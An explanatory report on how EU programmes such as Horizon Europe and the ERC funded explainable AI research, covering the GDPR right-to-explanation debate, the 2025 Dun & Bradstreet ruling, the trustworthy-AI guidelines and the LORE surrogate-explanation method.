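# European Union Research Funding for Explainable and Trustworthy AI

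## EU research programmes and two ways of explaining an AI model

The European Union funds research through framework programmes, which are multi-year budgets with their own rules. Horizon 2020 covered 2014 to 2020. Horizon Europe covers 2021 to 2027 and has a budget of €95.5 billion, according to *Horizon Europe* (2024), a factsheet from UKRO, an office that advises British research institutions on EU funding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages the programmes.

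Since the late 2010s, some of this money has gone to explainable AI, the study of how to give people reasons for what an AI system does. This work is needed because nobody writes the rules that most modern AI systems follow. Engineers set up a model, a program containing thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and a training process changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers call the finished model a black box because, although it may work well, nobody can tell why it produced an output by reading the numbers.

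The Commission wants this research to produce "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and "human-centric AI", which serves people and respects their rights and their control over decisions. In 2019 a group of experts turned the idea of trustworthy AI into seven requirements. Stix (2021), a survey of the EU's AI policy, suggested that this focus on "ethical AI" could set the EU apart from the United States and China. It is less clear whether the focus also shaped the science. That depends a good deal on who chooses the research topics.

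### Who chooses the subject

The European Commission chooses the research topics for most Horizon Europe funding. The programme has about €53.5 billion for global challenges and industrial competitiveness, which includes most thematic calls, and about €25 billion for scientific excellence, which includes the European Research Council. These figures come from Steinbeis Europa's *Themenblatt Digitale & Industrielle Technologien* (2023), a German guide for applicants.

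A thematic call begins with a work programme, a document that usually covers two years and lists what research the European Commission will fund and on what conditions. Each numbered item in a call is a topic, with its own text, budget and expected outcomes. Under the Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes*, an application is eligible only if its content corresponds "wholly or in part" to the topic description. Applicants normally have to form a consortium of at least three independent organisations, each from a different country, including at least one from an EU member state.

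A topic may also specify how close to practical use the work must come. The Commission measures this with technology readiness levels (TRLs). At level 1 researchers have observed a basic principle, at level 3 they have an experimental proof of the concept, at level 5 they have validated the technology in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the system has been proven in operation.

The European Research Council (ERC), by contrast, does not set research topics. One researcher, the principal investigator, proposes a project in any field, and a university or other institution agrees to host it. In its 2027 work programme, the ERC (2026) offers up to €1.5 million to researchers within ten years of their doctorate, €2 million to those between five and fifteen years past it, and €2.5 million to established leaders, each for up to five years. Groups of two to four researchers can apply for up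 to €10 million. The main calls for 2027 total about €2.7 billion, for a little over a thousand grants.

For all of these, "excellence is the sole criterion of evaluation". Panels of scientists ask whether the question is important, the aims ambitious, the approach convincing and the researcher able to carry it out. None of their questions concerns social benefit, industrial use or EU policy. They first read a short version of the proposal with the applicant's record, keep at most 44 proposals per panel for the individual grants, then read the full proposals and interview the applicants. The ERC divides its budget among the panels according to how much money each panel's applicants request, so the balance between disciplines also follows demand.

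ERC grants are not entirely free of policy. The ERC's Scientific Council writes the yearly programme and the Commission adopts it, and every proposal that a panel recommends goes through an ethics review. The ERC also publishes reports on how its grants contribute to EU priorities, including one on human-centric and trustworthy AI, but it sorts the grants by priority only after awarding them. Policy may also influence researchers less directly, since someone who has watched the EU legislate on automated decisions may choose to study them even if no call requires it.

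### From a strategy to a grant agreement

The thematic route can be traced through policy documents. In April 2018 the European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which proposed funding research after 2020 "in fields such as explainable AI". In a footnote, the Commission said that developers should build AI systems in a way that "allows humans to understand (the basis of) their actions", to increase transparency and reduce the risk of bias or error. Another footnote made "putting the human at the centre" the guiding principle of all support for AI research. The Commission also expected the ERC to fund fundamental research on the basis of scientific excellence, so the strategy already separated the two routes.

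Two years later, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) made the idea part of a plan for regulation. The Commission argued that people would not take up AI they could not trust, and proposed an "ecosystem of trust" built on rules for high-risk systems. It also suggested that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which people write the rules, might make outcomes easier to explain.

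The European Commission then cited the White Paper in its *Horizon Europe* work programme for 2023 and 2024, in support of the view that trust in AI "requires in particular improving transparency (explainability, expected levels of performance)". The passage introduces a group of topics under the heading of "human-centred and ethical development" of technology, and applicants to any of them had to describe a credible pathway to that goal.

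One of those topics, from 2024, was *Explainable and Robust AI*, listed in CORDIS, the Commission's public database of funded projects. By then the Commission wanted systems that could explain how they reached a conclusion "in a way that it is meaningful to the user". An earlier version of the topic, reposted by the funding site Up2Europe, had projects starting at technology readiness level 2 or 3 and ending at 4 or 5, roughly from a concept to something that works in a laboratory or a realistic setting.

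In 2018, "humans" were to understand the basis of a system's actions, a word that covers scientists taking the model apart. By 2024, the explanation had to mean something to "the user", which fits a bank customer or a doctor much better than such a scientist. But the 2024 topic was wider than explanations for users. The Commission conceded that current methods normally cannot explain the outputs of generative AI, such as chatbots, and it wanted "foundational AI and machine learning research". Its suggested methods did not include taking models apart, but applicants could use other methods.

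Independent experts then score each proposal out of five on each of three criteria: excellence, impact and quality of implementation. Under the European Commission's current rules, the topic text affects two of these scores. For excellence, the experts consider the merits of the work only "to the extent that the proposed work corresponds" to the work programme's description. For impact, they judge whether the proposal has a credible pathway to the outcomes the Commission specified. A proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total, so one that scores 5 for excellence, 5 for implementation and 2 for impact fails despite its total of 12. If two proposals tie, the one that covers parts of the call missed by higher-ranked proposals takes priority.

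The Commission advises applicants to stay "as close as possible to the award criteria", and the competition gives them little reason to do otherwise. *Explainable & Robust AI*, a presentation by Dham, an adviser at the EU's delegation in India, gives the 2024 topic's budget as €15 million, at €7.5 million a project, which is enough for two projects. DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021 - 2027)* (2024), which reposted the Commission's notices, gives the number of proposals as 131.

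The final document is a grant agreement, which sets out the legal rights and obligations of the funded organisations and the body that pays them. The topic's wording usually carries over into it. For example, AIXPERT, a consortium project under the same 2024 call, promises "explainable, accountable, and transparent AI systems" and demonstrations in fields such as healthcare and recruitment, according to CORDIS's *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models*. This shared wording is weak evidence about the research itself, since applicants know which words help a proposal score well.

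The European Commission has recently made its research programme less prescriptive. In the *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction* (2025), it reports cutting the number of topics by 35% and the programme's length by 33% compared with 2023 and 2024. It also uses more "open topics", in which it defines the outcomes and applicants choose the methods. This gives researchers more say over how they work than over what the work is for.

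### A refused loan

What counts as an explanation depends on who needs it and why. Suppose a bank uses a points table to score loan applicants, adding two points for every €1,000 of yearly income and subtracting one for every €1,000 of debt and fifteen for every missed payment. It lends to anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant who earns €30,000, owes €5,000 and has missed two payments scores 60 − 5 − 30 = 25, so the bank refuses the loan.

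A user-facing explanation gives reasons for an output to the person who uses the system, is affected by its decision or audits it. Here the bank can tell the applicant that the missed payments lowered the score by 30 points and the debt lowered it by only 5. It can add that with one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been exactly 40 and the loan would have been approved. Researchers call this second statement a counterfactual explanation. The applicant can act on it, for instance by showing that one of the payments was on time.

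The points table is interpretable by design because anyone can read the reasons for a decision directly from it. The sum 60 − 5 − 30 is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for one decision. The whole table is a global explanation, since it covers every decision the bank could make with it.

Now the bank replaces the table with a neural network that has learned from past loans and takes in a hundred facts about each applicant, including their address. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. The bank still refuses the applicant, but it no longer has a table to show them. It would usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model.

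A common method is to build a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one. An engineer makes several thousand slightly altered copies of the application, with a little more income or one fewer missed payment, for example, and records the network's answer to each. The engineer then fits a short table of points, or a few rules, to those answers. The explanation is local if the surrogate only has to imitate the network for people like this applicant. A global surrogate has to imitate the network for everybody, which is much harder to do with a table short enough to read.

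The weakness of this method is that it uses only the network's inputs and answers. Two networks that always give the same answers will get the same surrogate, however differently they work inside. This may not matter to the applicant, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what the network will do in an untested situation.

Reverse engineering, also called mechanistic interpretability, examines a model's components and activations to work out how it computes its outputs. CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making*, which describes an ERC grant in Pisa, gives an example much like the loan. A wealthy man gets a very low credit card limit, and nobody at the bank can say why. A long investigation finds that an algorithm lowered his score because the former owner of his house had bad credit.

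A good post-hoc method might report that the applicant's address weighed most in a loan refusal. A reverse engineer would want to know what the network does with the address. She might record the activations for many applicants and find a group of units that respond strongly to homes where somebody once defaulted. That is only a correlation, so she switches those units off and runs the application again. If the network now approves the loan, she has evidence that the refusal depended on them. If it refuses again, either she has the wrong units or the network can reach the same answer another way.

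The researcher's findings can be local, explaining what produced one refusal, or global, explaining what certain units in the model do for every applicant. They are of little direct use to the man the bank refused, who needs to know that his address was the reason and perhaps how to appeal. They might matter a great deal to the bank or its regulator, because the same units could be lowering the scores of thousands of other people.

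The two approaches overlap. Reverse engineering also starts with a finished model, so it is loosely post-hoc too, and someone could turn its results into plain reasons for a customer. But the approaches require different skills and have different tests of success. A user-facing explanation has to make sense to a person and be accurate enough to act on, while a reverse-engineered account has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the model's parts.

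The EU's requirements for trustworthy AI, and its human-centric framing, may have led the researchers it funded to focus on user-facing explanations and legal compliance rather than reverse-engineering large models. If so, the effect should be strong in consortium projects, whose topics the Commission set, and weak or absent among ERC grants.

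## 2016 to 2020: the law and ethics guidelines that defined explanation

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in April 2016, two years before the European Commission proposed funding research on explainable AI. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. The GDPR also regulates decisions that computers make about people, and it took effect in May 2018.

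The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had to write into its own law. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, and it also covers companies outside the EU that process the data of people in the EU. For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Companies that used machine learning therefore had good reason to find out what explanations they owed people, but the wording of the law made this hard.

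### Four articles and a recital

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, express a point of view and contest the decision.

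Articles 13 and 14 set out what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, either from them or from somebody else. If it makes automated decisions of this kind, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the decisions' significance and "envisaged consequences" for them. Article 15 entitles people to request the same information.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which says the safeguards around an automated decision should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles that give the legislators' reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own.

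### The dispute over a right to explanation

Two months after the EU adopted the law, the Oxford researchers Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that it would "effectively create" such a right. They relied mainly on the phrase about the logic involved, and thought an organisation's explanation should at least show how the facts fed into a model relate to its predictions. Someone could then find out which facts counted most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

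They were also concerned about discrimination. Removing ethnicity from the data achieves little if the model can infer it from a postcode, and removing everything that correlates with ethnicity may leave the model unable to make useful predictions. It is better to see how the model uses the data it has.

In 2016, two researchers who took the right to explanation seriously were pessimistic about neural networks, and asked "what hope is there" of explaining the weights, the adjustable numbers inside one. They saw more promise in measuring how strongly each input influences the output with only "black-box access" to the model, which is all that a surrogate model needs. They were already recommending methods that ignore a model's internals, though this was as much a judgement about technical feasibility as about the law.

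In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that Goodman and Flaxman had misread the law. An organisation can explain how its system works in general or why it reached a particular decision. Before the decision, only the general explanation is possible. The bank in the earlier example could tell every applicant in advance that it looks at income, debt and missed payments. After refusing one of them, it could also say that two missed payments had lowered that person's score by 30 points. People who spoke of a right to explanation usually meant an explanation of a particular decision.

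Wachter and colleagues then checked the parts of the GDPR where such a right might be found. The safeguards required by Article 22 do not include an explanation. The recital cannot create the right, because the EU's highest court has held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The omission also looked deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation of the decision. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting those words in a recital instead, and the negotiators did so.

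Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR do not give people a right to have a specific decision explained, because organisations must provide the required information when they collect the data, before they have decided anything. Article 15 was harder to dismiss because a person can request information after a decision as well as before. They replied that it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and that the "envisaged" consequences it mentions are future ones. They concluded that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

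Their argument about Article 22 is strong, especially given the drafting history. Their argument about Article 15 is weaker because it relies on one word in a phrase about consequences, while "the logic involved" is a separate item on the list. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) is less categorical. It describes the provisions as a "strange mishmash of texts" that does not firmly establish a right to explanation, and warns that member states might interpret them differently.

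How much the dispute matters depends on the model. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that if a model is simple and fully disclosed, a person can work out an individual decision from the general explanation. An applicant with the bank's points table can calculate a score of 25 and see what lowered it, but someone who knows only that a neural network considers a hundred facts, including their address, learns almost nothing about their own refusal. The legal uncertainty was therefore greatest for the models that were hardest to explain.

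But everyone in the dispute accepted that the explanation was for the person the decision affected. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators, took the same view in guidelines it revised in February 2018. It wrote that organisations should find simple ways to tell people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but did not necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm.

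The regulators had experts in mind in one recommendation, "algorithmic auditing", which means testing algorithms to prove that they work as intended and do not produce discriminatory or mistaken results. A table in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) lists the recommendation's audience as designers, programmers and certifiers, and its goal as improving the model. An auditor might well want to know what a network's units do, but can run most of these tests without looking inside the network.

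### A €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

CK wanted to know how the firm had reached this result, but the firm claimed trade secrecy. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information, but the firm still gave her nothing more. Its earlier disclosures were odd, as it had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

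CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the court appointed an expert. The expert said the firm had to give her the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the firm should also give her a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" required.

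In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union first compared translations of the law. The word corresponding to "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and the court decided that all these senses applied together. It then considered the purpose of the right, noting that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced for them.

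Goodman and Flaxman had predicted this outcome. Wachter and colleagues had been right that recital 71 is not legally binding, but the judges used it to interpret Article 15, which is. Wachter and colleagues had also acknowledged that later case law might establish a right to explanation, although they were thinking of Article 22.

CK is not entitled to everything on the expert's list. The judges held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, however complex the system is. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

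A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria's general rule against disclosure in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it left the decision in CK's case to the Vienna court.

The judges' suggestion about changes in the data is effectively a counterfactual explanation. A company can produce one for any model by changing the input data and running the model again, without knowing how the model works inside. The words "actually applied" are more demanding, because a surrogate model can give a neat but wrong account of a network. A regulator who doubted a company's account might want someone to examine the network itself, but reasons that the customer can follow satisfy the right that the Court recognised.

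Researchers on the first funded projects worked before the ruling, while the legal question was still open. Meanwhile, the Commission's experts were writing a broader account of what AI systems should explain.

### Seven requirements for trustworthy AI

In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The guidelines are not law, and they express the group's opinion, not necessarily the Commission's.

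Of the three components of trustworthy AI, the lawful one includes compliance with the GDPR. The group wanted robustness in a system's social setting as well as in its technology, since a well-meant system can still do harm. The experts concentrated on the ethical and robust components and turned them into seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody can supervise or override the system.
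- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with AI.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to everyone.
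- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and is sustainable.
- Accountability: somebody is responsible for the results, outsiders can audit the system, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

Explanation falls mainly under the transparency requirement, along with keeping records of the data and processes behind a decision and telling people about the system's limits. The experts also based all seven requirements on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability".

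Under this principle, developers should, as far as possible, explain a decision to the people it directly or indirectly affects, so that they can contest it. People should be able to demand an explanation whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives. The explanation should be timely and suit the expertise of the recipient, who might be a layperson, regulator or researcher. How much developers must explain depends on the context and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The principle goes further than the GDPR in also covering systems that only advise a human decision-maker.

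The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI include researchers among the people who may receive explanations. The guidelines also list explainable AI research among the technical methods for achieving trustworthy AI, describe it as trying to understand a system's underlying mechanisms, and call explaining neural networks an open challenge. A researcher who wanted to reverse-engineer a neural network could have quoted that passage in a grant proposal.

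The experts accepted that developers cannot always explain why a model produced an output. In such "black box" cases, developers may need to take other measures, such as keeping records, allowing audits and being open about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. A company could therefore meet the guidelines through these measures without anyone learning how its network computes.

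### Two questions on a checklist

The experts attached a draft checklist to the guidelines, and organisations tested it from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The experts also interviewed fifty companies in depth before presenting the final version in July 2020. *ALTAI* recommends that designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers fill in the list together.

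The explainability section of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) has an ambitious stated scope, covering the ability to explain both the system's "technical processes" and the reasoning behind its decisions. But its only two questions are whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions.

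Neither question is about whether the explanation is true. A company could answer yes to both even if the explanation it gave users was clear and popular but wrong. The experts ask elsewhere about the accuracy of the system's outputs, but that is a separate matter, because a model can make good predictions for reasons that nobody has correctly identified.

Two other questions are more closely related to how a model works. Under traceability, the experts ask whether the organisation can trace which model or rules led to a decision. For a neural network, a log of model versions would be enough to do this. Under reliability, they ask developers whose systems keep learning while in use whether they have considered the consequences of a system "learning novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". This is a good question, and reverse engineering is one way to investigate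 it, but the experts do not suggest any method.

The checklist was voluntary, and the group declined to guarantee that a system which passed would meet the seven requirements. Binding rules for high-risk systems came only with the EU's AI Act of 2024. But the GDPR, the guidelines and the checklist all pointed researchers toward explanations that people outside the laboratory can use.

### The first grants

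Horizon 2020 began to fund explainable AI while the experts were still writing the ethics guidelines. AI4EU, a consortium project with about €20 million, started in January 2019. Its main purpose was to build an online platform where European researchers and companies could share AI tools and data. Explainable AI was one of its five research areas.

In 2019, CHIST-ERA, a network of national research funders with Horizon 2020 support, opened a call on explainable machine learning that led to 12 projects. In CHIST-ERA calls, each national agency normally pays for the teams in its own country, so the call is evidence that European governments also wanted this research and that the EU's own priorities may not fully explain the funding. The ERC grant in Pisa for explaining decisions to people also began that year, on a subject the researcher had chosen.

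AI4EU helped to fund *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) that is one of the most widely cited papers in the field. Its twelve authors came from universities, research centres and companies in Spain and France, including the telecoms company Telefónica. They reviewed about 400 publications and proposed their own definition, under which an AI is explainable, "given an audience", if it supplies details or reasons that let that audience follow how it works.

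The words "given an audience" in this definition mean that a model is explainable only to particular people. The bank's points table may be clear to a loan officer and baffling to an applicant who has never seen one, and a diagram of a network's activations may be clear only to a handful of specialists. The audiences in the survey include people affected by a decision, regulators, and developers who want to improve the model.

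The survey's emphasis on the audience resembles the guidelines' call for explanations suited to the person who receives them, but its argument draws on other sources. It started from David Gunning's definition of Explainable AI, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme was to help "human users" understand, trust and manage AI systems, and its focus on users did not come from the European guidelines. The survey criticised the definition for leaving out purposes such as fairness and establishing causes. It then took a dictionary definition of "explanation" and observed that whether something is clear depends on who is listening.

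The timing also suggests that EU funding alone does not explain the field's growth. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues counted publications and found that interest spread through the research community only from 2017, after the EU adopted the GDPR but before AI4EU, the guidelines or the CHIST-ERA call existed. The GDPR, the American programme and the success of neural networks may each have contributed to the growth, but a count of papers cannot separate their effects.

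The paper acknowledges that the definition creates a practical problem, because it is hard to measure objectively whether a person has understood something. It is easier to measure how far a method has simplified a model's internals, for instance by counting the parameters that remain. The field had no general way to measure the quality of an explanation, so when a project promised explanations for users, nobody could yet test them well.

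The survey also has a separate classification for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The classification includes methods that explain a network layer by layer and methods that study representation vectors, the lists of activations with which a network encodes an input. A researcher can look for a pattern in those activations that corresponds to something people recognise, such as stripes in a photograph, and then check whether the network relies on it. Because the survey reviews other people's research, it is good evidence that EU-funded researchers knew about these methods, but not that EU grants had paid to develop them.

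## 2019 to 2025: European Research Council grants for explaining decisions to people

The ERC grant in Pisa was an Advanced Grant, which is for established leaders. It went to Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist at ISTI-CNR, part of Italy's National Research Council. She named the project XAI, the usual abbreviation for explainable AI. ISTI-CNR's announcement, *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*, lists the award as €2.5 million over five years, though the project ran until September 2025.

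In the project summary on CORDIS, she planned to explain decisions to people by expressing explanations as logical rules, working out the reasons for single decisions, and combining many of these local explanations into simple global ones. She also promised an "ethical-legal framework" that would compare the results with legal standards and with "the right of explanation provisions of the GDPR", although lawyers were still arguing about whether the GDPR had any such provisions.

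Her group already had these plans before the grant. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, which the group released in June 2018, contains the same three-part programme in nearly the same words. A month earlier, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) had introduced the group's main method, LORE, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. So the ERC's money let these researchers do much more work on user-facing explanations, but they had already turned to the subject without it.

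The GDPR is a more likely influence, though it cannot be the only one. Guidotti and colleagues wanted to give people the explanations that the GDPR prescribes, and they misquoted its phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" as "meaningful explanations of the logic involved". But three of the paper's six authors had published on discrimination in data mining in 2008, ten years before the GDPR took effect, and the group saw explanation as a more general version of that problem.

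The project's final report on CORDIS, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, lists five lines of research: explanation algorithms, languages for expressing explanations, an online platform for sharing data and methods, case studies with users, and the ethical and legal framework. The team counted about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses, and described LORE as the core of its algorithms.

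### Breeding neighbours for a refused applicant

LORE stands for "local rule-based explanations". Guidotti and colleagues assumed that people want to know the reasons for a decision about themselves, that they can follow simple logical rules, and that whoever runs LORE can run as many cases as necessary through the black-box model. They thought the last assumption would hold in a court case, or in a company testing its own product. They made no assumptions about the type of model and deliberately ignored its internals.

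Suppose a neural network has refused a loan to the same applicant, who earns €30,000, owes €5,000 and has missed two payments. The network uses only these three facts. All the numbers are invented except LORE's own settings.

LORE first makes up people who resemble him. It starts with 500 identical copies of his application and changes them over ten generations, roughly as a breeder would. In each generation it keeps the fittest applications, swaps some values between pairs of them, and replaces other values with random ones, which it draws according to how common they are among real applicants. This is a genetic algorithm. LORE runs it twice, because it needs some neighbours whom the network would refuse and some whom it would approve. Each run has its own definition of fitness:

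fitness for the same decision = I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

fitness for the opposite decision = I(b(z) ≠ b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

Here x is the applicant, z is a made-up neighbour, and b(x) and b(z) are the network's decisions about them. The distance d(x, z) runs from 0 for identical applications to 1 for completely different ones. I(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

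Suppose the network refuses a neighbour who owes €6,000 and is otherwise the same as the applicant, at a distance of 0.05. In the search for refusals, this neighbour scores 1 + 0.95 − 0 = 1.95. An exact copy of the applicant scores only 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the search moves away from copies. In the search for approvals, a neighbour with one missed payment, at a distance of 0.1, scores 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9, while one who earns €90,000, at a distance of 0.6, scores 1 + 0.4 − 0 = 1.4. LORE therefore gives higher scores to approved applications that differ less from the refused one. Many of the neighbours end up close to the boundary, where a small change in the facts changes the decision.

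LORE then fits a decision tree to the thousand neighbours and the network's decisions about them. A decision tree is a series of questions, each about one fact, in which every answer leads either to another question or to a decision. Suppose that the tree for this applicant works as follows:

- People with two or more missed payments get a loan only if they earn more than €45,000 and owe no more than €3,000.
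- People with one missed payment or none get a loan if they owe no more than €12,000.

The applicant has missed two payments and earns less than €45,000, so the decision tree predicts a refusal. LORE combines the conditions on his path through the tree into a rule that the bank can give him as the reason: anyone with two or more missed payments and an income of €45,000 or less is refused.

To find a counterfactual explanation, LORE checks every route through the tree that ends in approval and counts the conditions that the applicant fails. On the route for people with two or more missed payments, he fails two conditions, because he earns too little and owes too much. On the route for people with fewer missed payments, he fails only the condition on missed payments. LORE keeps the routes with the fewest failures, so the bank can tell him that it would have approved the loan if he had missed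 one payment instead of two.

Such advice may be impossible to follow. Guidotti and colleagues give an example based on data about American defendants, in which a model rates a man as high-risk because he is 39 or younger, African-American and a repeat offender. According to the counterfactual rules, he would not be rated high-risk if he were over 40 or Native American. He cannot change his age or race, but the rules could be very useful to his lawyer because they suggest that the model takes race into account.

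### How well the tree matches the model

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets: 48,842 people with their incomes, more than 10,000 American defendants, and 1,000 German borrowers. They trained three kinds of black box (support vector machines, random forests of 100 trees, and neural networks) on 80% of each dataset, then used LORE to explain the models' decisions about the remaining people.

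They measured how often the tree and the black box agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They also replaced the genetic algorithm with simpler ways of finding neighbours, such as taking the closest real people and adding random made-up ones. These are the averages over all the data and models:

| Where the tree and the black box had to agree | Genetic neighbours (LORE) | Real and random neighbours |
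|---|---|---|
| The neighbours used to fit the tree | 0.993 | 0.904 |
| The person whose decision LORE was explaining | 0.962 | 0.946 |
| Neighbours to whom the rule applies | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Neighbours to whom the counterfactual rules apply | 0.756 | 0.712 |
| The changed case that should reverse the decision | 0.588 | 0.494 |

The score of 0.993 makes the tree look better than it is, because it was measured on the examples from which the tree learned. The score of 0.962 for the person in question is more informative and still good. The genetic algorithm also improved the results in every row. But the result in the last row is poor. In about four out of ten cases, the tree predicted that a change would reverse the black box's decision, and it did not. The bank would have told those applicants something false, and some might have spent a year paying off a debt because of it.

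The results support explaining one person at a time. When Guidotti and colleagues fitted a single tree for everybody in the German data, its fidelity was 0.571, compared with 0.988 for LORE's local trees. On the defendant data, the single tree reached 0.935, but it was 12 questions deep, while the local trees averaged fewer than five.

The comparison with earlier methods is less one-sided than the team's final report suggests. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, fits a weighted sum around each case, while LORE fits a tree. LORE matched the black box's decision more often than LIME in six of nine comparisons, but for neural networks LIME did better on two of the three data sets.

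### When the surrogate is wrong

The main objection to this kind of work is that a surrogate can misdescribe the model it imitates. LORE's counterfactual scores are evidence of this. Its genetic algorithm also changes each fact about a person separately, so it can produce unlikely people, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work history. The network was not trained on anyone like that, so its decisions about such people may be close to arbitrary, but LORE still fits the tree to those decisions.

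LORE's explanations also depend partly on chance, so a customer who asked twice about the same refusal could get different reasons. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times on the same cases and compared which facts appeared in the rules. For neural networks, the average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.83, where 1 means the facts were identical every time. Anchor, a rival method that also produces rules, scored lower, between 0.53 and 0.79.

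The project's basic reply is that LORE does not have to imitate the whole model. The boundary between approval and refusal may be very complicated overall, but Guidotti and colleagues thought there was "a high chance" that it would be simple near any one person. In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022) tried to make the imitation steadier. They made LORE generate several neighbourhoods for each case, fit a tree to each, and merge the trees into one, so that an unlucky set of neighbours has less influence. They also tried to avoid counterfactuals that nobody could act on, and reported success on both problems. The project's software library lets other researchers measure and compare explanation methods, since bad surrogates are otherwise hard to spot.

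This is a good reply to the complaint that explanations are unstable or inaccurate. Counterfactuals have an even simpler safeguard. Before telling the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, the bank can run the changed application through the network. This takes one query, and if the network approves the application, the statement is true however inaccurate the tree is. There is no equally easy way to check the reasons in the main rule. Merging trees makes those reasons more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

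### Images, medical records and whole models

The original LORE works only on tables, where each column has a meaning, and the 2018 version handles only decisions with two possible outcomes. Photographs have no such columns, and people learn little from a rule about the brightness of one pixel. According to CORDIS, the Pisa team solved this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and can rebuild a picture from such a list. Its program ABELE makes up neighbours by changing the numbers in the list and fits a simple model to the black box's decisions about them. It then turns some of the neighbours back into pictures, so the user sees examples that the black box puts in the same class as the original picture and others that it puts in a different class. LAST does something similar for measurements over time.

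Medical records needed another approach because a patient's history is a sequence of hospital visits, each with a list of diagnosis codes, and changing codes at random would produce nonsense. Doctor XAI therefore makes up similar patients using the official classification of diseases, which groups related conditions on the same branch. *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, gives the example of acidosis, code 276.2, which belongs with other disorders of fluid and acid balance under 276. Like LORE, Doctor XAI uses none of the model's internal parameters.

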